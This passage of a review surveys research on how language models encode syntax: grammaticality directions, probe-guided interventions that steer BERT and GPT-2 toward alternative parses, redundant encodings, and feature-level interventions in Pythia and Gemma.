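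Agarwal and colleagues show that UUAS is a poor measure of a model's grammatical ability, and they recommend tests like BLiMP as the standard instead. They tested only English and only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Grammaticality as a direction

BLiMP is an imperfect measure of grammatical knowledge because a sentence's probability depends on how common and plausible its words are, as well as on its grammar. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, instead looked for grammaticality in the vectors of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen3.

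Their probe needs almost no training. They averaged the last layer's vector for the full stop or question mark over grammatical sentences, then over ungrammatical ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a single direction, θ. After centring the vectors, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its vector *x* has a positive inner product with θ.

Li and Kim computed the direction θ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. They counted a test set as a success if the probe beat the same probe with shuffled labels significantly and by at least 5 points. The share of successes ranged from 13% for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, to 94% for Qwen3-14B. θ also worked across phenomena, and in the Llama models it carried over from English to other languages with little loss.

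To test whether θ only tracks probability, they computed it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They also removed from θ whatever it shared with directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties, which made little difference except in small models.

When Li and Kim used θ to choose between the two sentences of a minimal pair, θ was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones. A large model's vectors can therefore distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in cases where its probabilities don't, so BLiMP accuracy may understate what the model encodes.

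None of this connects θ to a syntactic tree. A model could place ungrammatical sentences on one side because it fails to build a tree for them, or because it detects a local clash such as "guests donates". Li and Kim write that the link to syntactic structure has yet to be established, and suggest testing whether probes for structure fail on ungrammatical sentences. They did not change any vectors, so θ may have no influence on the model's predictions.

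### Pushing BERT towards another parse

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, altered the syntactic tree encoded in BERT and recorded how its predictions changed. They chose sentences with two possible parses and a blank for BERT to fill, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". With "were", the woman saw that the boy and the dog were both falling. With "was", the sentence makes two statements, that the woman saw the boy and that the dog was falling. "Boy" and "dog" are one link apart in the tree for "were" and three links apart in the tree for "was", where the path between them runs through "saw" and "falling".

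They ran BERT-large up to a chosen layer and took the vectors of the whole sentence. A probe for that layer, already trained on the Penn Treebank, predicted the tree distances. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the vectors by gradient descent until the predictions matched the distances in one of the two parses as closely as possible. They then fed the adjusted vectors into the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of words that fit each parse.

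With a linear probe and ordinary gradient descent, the adjustment is simple. If the squared distance between "boy" and "dog" is too large, the gradient for the vector of "boy" is

2BᵀB(*h*boy − *h*dog).

A step against this gradient moves "boy" towards "dog" along the directions that the probe reads.

Over 243 sentences of this form, BERT gave "were" and "are" higher probabilities with vectors adjusted to the plural parse than with the original vectors. The difference was significant at layers 6 to 14. Tucker and colleagues also used 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". The blank needs a subject such as "she" if "vet" is the object of "scratched", and an adverb such as "immediately" if "vet" is the subject of "ran". Adjusting the vectors to either parse made the matching kind of word more likely, significantly so at layers 5 to 19.

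These figures come from a three-layer non-linear distance probe. Hewitt and Manning's linear distance probe produced a smaller shift of the same kind, and the depth probe had no consistent effect. So the experiment is good evidence that BERT's later layers use something that a distance probe can find, but weaker evidence that they use the linear geometry in particular.

Tucker and colleagues found that adjusting the word vectors had no consistent effect in a BERT model further trained to answer questions. In one test, the model had to say who was desperate in the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge". The probe recovered the intended trees from the adjusted vectors, but the model's answers did not follow those trees.

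### Redundant copies of the tree

A null result like that could mean that the model doesn't use syntax, or that the researchers changed a copy of the tree that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model stores the tree twice, and the probe learns to decode one copy while the model's later layers use the other. Adjusting the vectors until the probe decodes a new parse would then leave the model's answers unchanged.

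In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT-base stores the same syntactic information more than once. They split each vector of 768 numbers in half and estimated how much information each half has about a word's tree depth. In the ordinary BERT model, the estimates were 3.2 bits for the first half, 3.8 for the second and 3.9 for the whole vector, so the second half has nearly all the depth information in the whole. The estimates look too high, since 3.9 bits would distinguish about 15 equally common depths, but the overlap between the halves is probably real.

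A word vector can hold several copies of the same syntactic information, and an ordinary probe may learn only one. Training the probe with dropout, which randomly switches off part of its input, makes it learn all the copies, so an adjustment through the probe changes all of them. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing but better at steering the model. With 40% of the input switched off during training, depth probes shifted BERT's choice between "was" and "were", which ordinary depth probes barely did.

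Adjusting vectors with the dropout probes also affected a question-answering model. For "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", adjusting the vectors to one parse made the model more likely to start its answer with "the men", and adjusting them to the other made it less likely. Effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Part of the difference from the 2021 results came from training the probes for longer, since even a distance probe without dropout now had a small effect.

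In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no adjustment changed the predictions by more than 1%. The test was not very informative, because for all of these prompts both models answered that the sentence follows.

Tucker and colleagues then tried to improve the question-answering model on prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", where "was" means that the cabinet was green and "were" would mean that the keys were. They adjusted the layer 4 vectors to match the correct parse of 288 such prompts, and the model's answers improved. This shows that the later layers can use a parse when someone supplies it, but not that they usually rely on the parse the model builds itself.

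Redundancy may also explain a result on attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer of a transformer. Four heads in the small GPT-2 model regularly attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced these heads to attend only to the wrong noun, such as "window" in "The woman by the window is". They then compared continuations such as "amused", which fits the woman, and "dusty", which fits the window. On a scale from 0, where the model treats the wrong noun as the subject, to 1, where it treats the correct noun as the subject, the average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

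Four randomly chosen heads had a larger effect than these four in 12% of simulations by this measure, and in 3.5% by a measure based on all possible next words. Only the second figure is below Timkey and Linzen's 5% threshold. Information about the subject evidently also reaches the prediction by other routes.

### GPT-2 and unfinished sentences

A left-to-right model has to predict the next word before it has seen the whole sentence, so an undirected tree over all the words poorly describes the information it needs. For example, "Even though the band left the party" could continue with a main clause such as "I stayed", which makes "party" the object of "left", or with "went on", which makes "party" the subject of a new clause.

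In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) first ran the structural probe on GPT-2 and found how the tree can change even though earlier vectors are fixed. In their example, the spanning tree links "party" to "left" before the model reads "went". The vector for "went" is then closer to "party" than "left" is, and the spanning tree replaces the old link.

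For the unfinished sentence, they used probes that imitate a parser, which keeps a stack of partial trees and at each step either links the top two or moves on to the next word. One probe chose each step using Hewitt and Manning's distances and depths, so that a short distance made a link likely. Another fed the vectors of the two top words into a small neural network. A third had no stack and used attention over all the words so far.

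Eisape and colleagues then moved GPT-2's hidden vectors in small steps that raised the probe's probability of one reading, and had GPT-2 predict the continuation. Only the small neural network probe steered the predictions as expected. At layer 2 of the small GPT-2 model, pushing towards the reading with a new clause made continuations like "went on" about eight times as likely. They also give this increase as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20, so they probably meant 3 bits. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

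Eisape and colleagues conclude that the best current account of parsing in GPT-2 is "stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based". Their distance-based probe was worse at parsing and did not work for steering the model. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a model uses its tree geometry, but the probe may have failed because of the particular formula that turned distances into parser steps.

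### What else the push moves

The main objection to all these experiments is that an adjustment may change more than the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a probe's distances depend partly on whether two nouns agree in number with the verb. Pulling "boy" and "dog" together might therefore also make the pair look more plural, and the model would then predict a plural verb without using the tree. The test with "she" and "immediately" is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on number. But the adjustment could still have marked "vet" as an object, which is a feature of one word and not a distance between words.

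Ordinary gradient descent through a linear probe changes a word vector only in the directions that the probe's matrix B reads. Tucker, Qian and Levy used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each of the vector's numbers separately, so their updates could also change directions that the probe ignores. A non-linear probe constrains the updates even less, because the directions it responds to vary from one vector to the next.

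A related worry is that the edits work like attacks on image recognition networks, where changes too small to see can make a network give any answer the attacker wants. Tucker, Qian and Levy reply that an attacker optimises the model's answer, whereas they optimised only the probe's output. Both target parses were also valid readings of the sentence. The procedure didn't optimise BERT's preference for "were", so a shift towards it needs an explanation. General damage to the vectors should affect the two conditions in similar ways, so the contrast between parses is evidence against that explanation. The contrast can't rule out an effect from other information that changes together with the parse.

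As a check, Eisape and colleagues used continuations that fit both readings or neither. Adjusting the vectors did not affect these as predicted, which suggests that the adjustment changed something besides the choice of reading. Adjustments may also produce vectors unlike any that the model computes by itself. Tucker and colleagues suspected this in 2022 when their strongest adjustments made the answers worse again.

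Researchers can measure the side effects of changing a model's vectors. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) removed from each sentence's vector the part associated with its sequence of parts of speech. A probe for that sequence then did much worse, while matching a sentence to its paraphrase became about 5% more successful. Removing a part that belonged to another sequence had little effect on either. The same pair of checks would suit a push on tree distances. After the push, number, part of speech and word meaning should be as easy to read from the vectors as before.

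### Interventions in newer models

Experiments that push a probe's tree towards another parse seem not to extend beyond BERT and GPT-2. Experiments on newer models have mostly changed other things. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin swapped verb vectors in 13 models and found that the probe's distances changed, but they did not measure whether the models' next-word predictions changed too.

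Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, criticise the probe of Eisape and colleagues for assuming a parsing mechanism that a language model is unlikely to have. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders to find features that influence how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B continue ambiguous sentences, and intervened on single features. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if he signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" starts the main clause. Pythia leaned towards the comma.

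The influential features included detectors for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". Pythia then preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Interventions on the trees need this kind of control.

The features they found are only part of the mechanism. A set of features that reproduced the model's preference exactly would score 1 on their measure of faithfulness, but the set they found scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other. These features' influence also depended on the task. Gemma 2 answered 71 to 83% of questions about such sentences correctly, but changing the syntactic features hardly affected its answers.

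Being a subject and ending a clause are features of single words, so this result shows that a model can act on grammatical roles, but not that it uses distances between words. If switching "bill" from object to subject also moved it away from "signed" in the probe space, the distances would at least follow the features that drive the prediction. Running a structural probe before and after the switch would test this. A test of the distances themselves could take two sentences with different parses, exchange only the part of a vector that the probe reads, and compare the effect with that of exchanging a random part of the same size.
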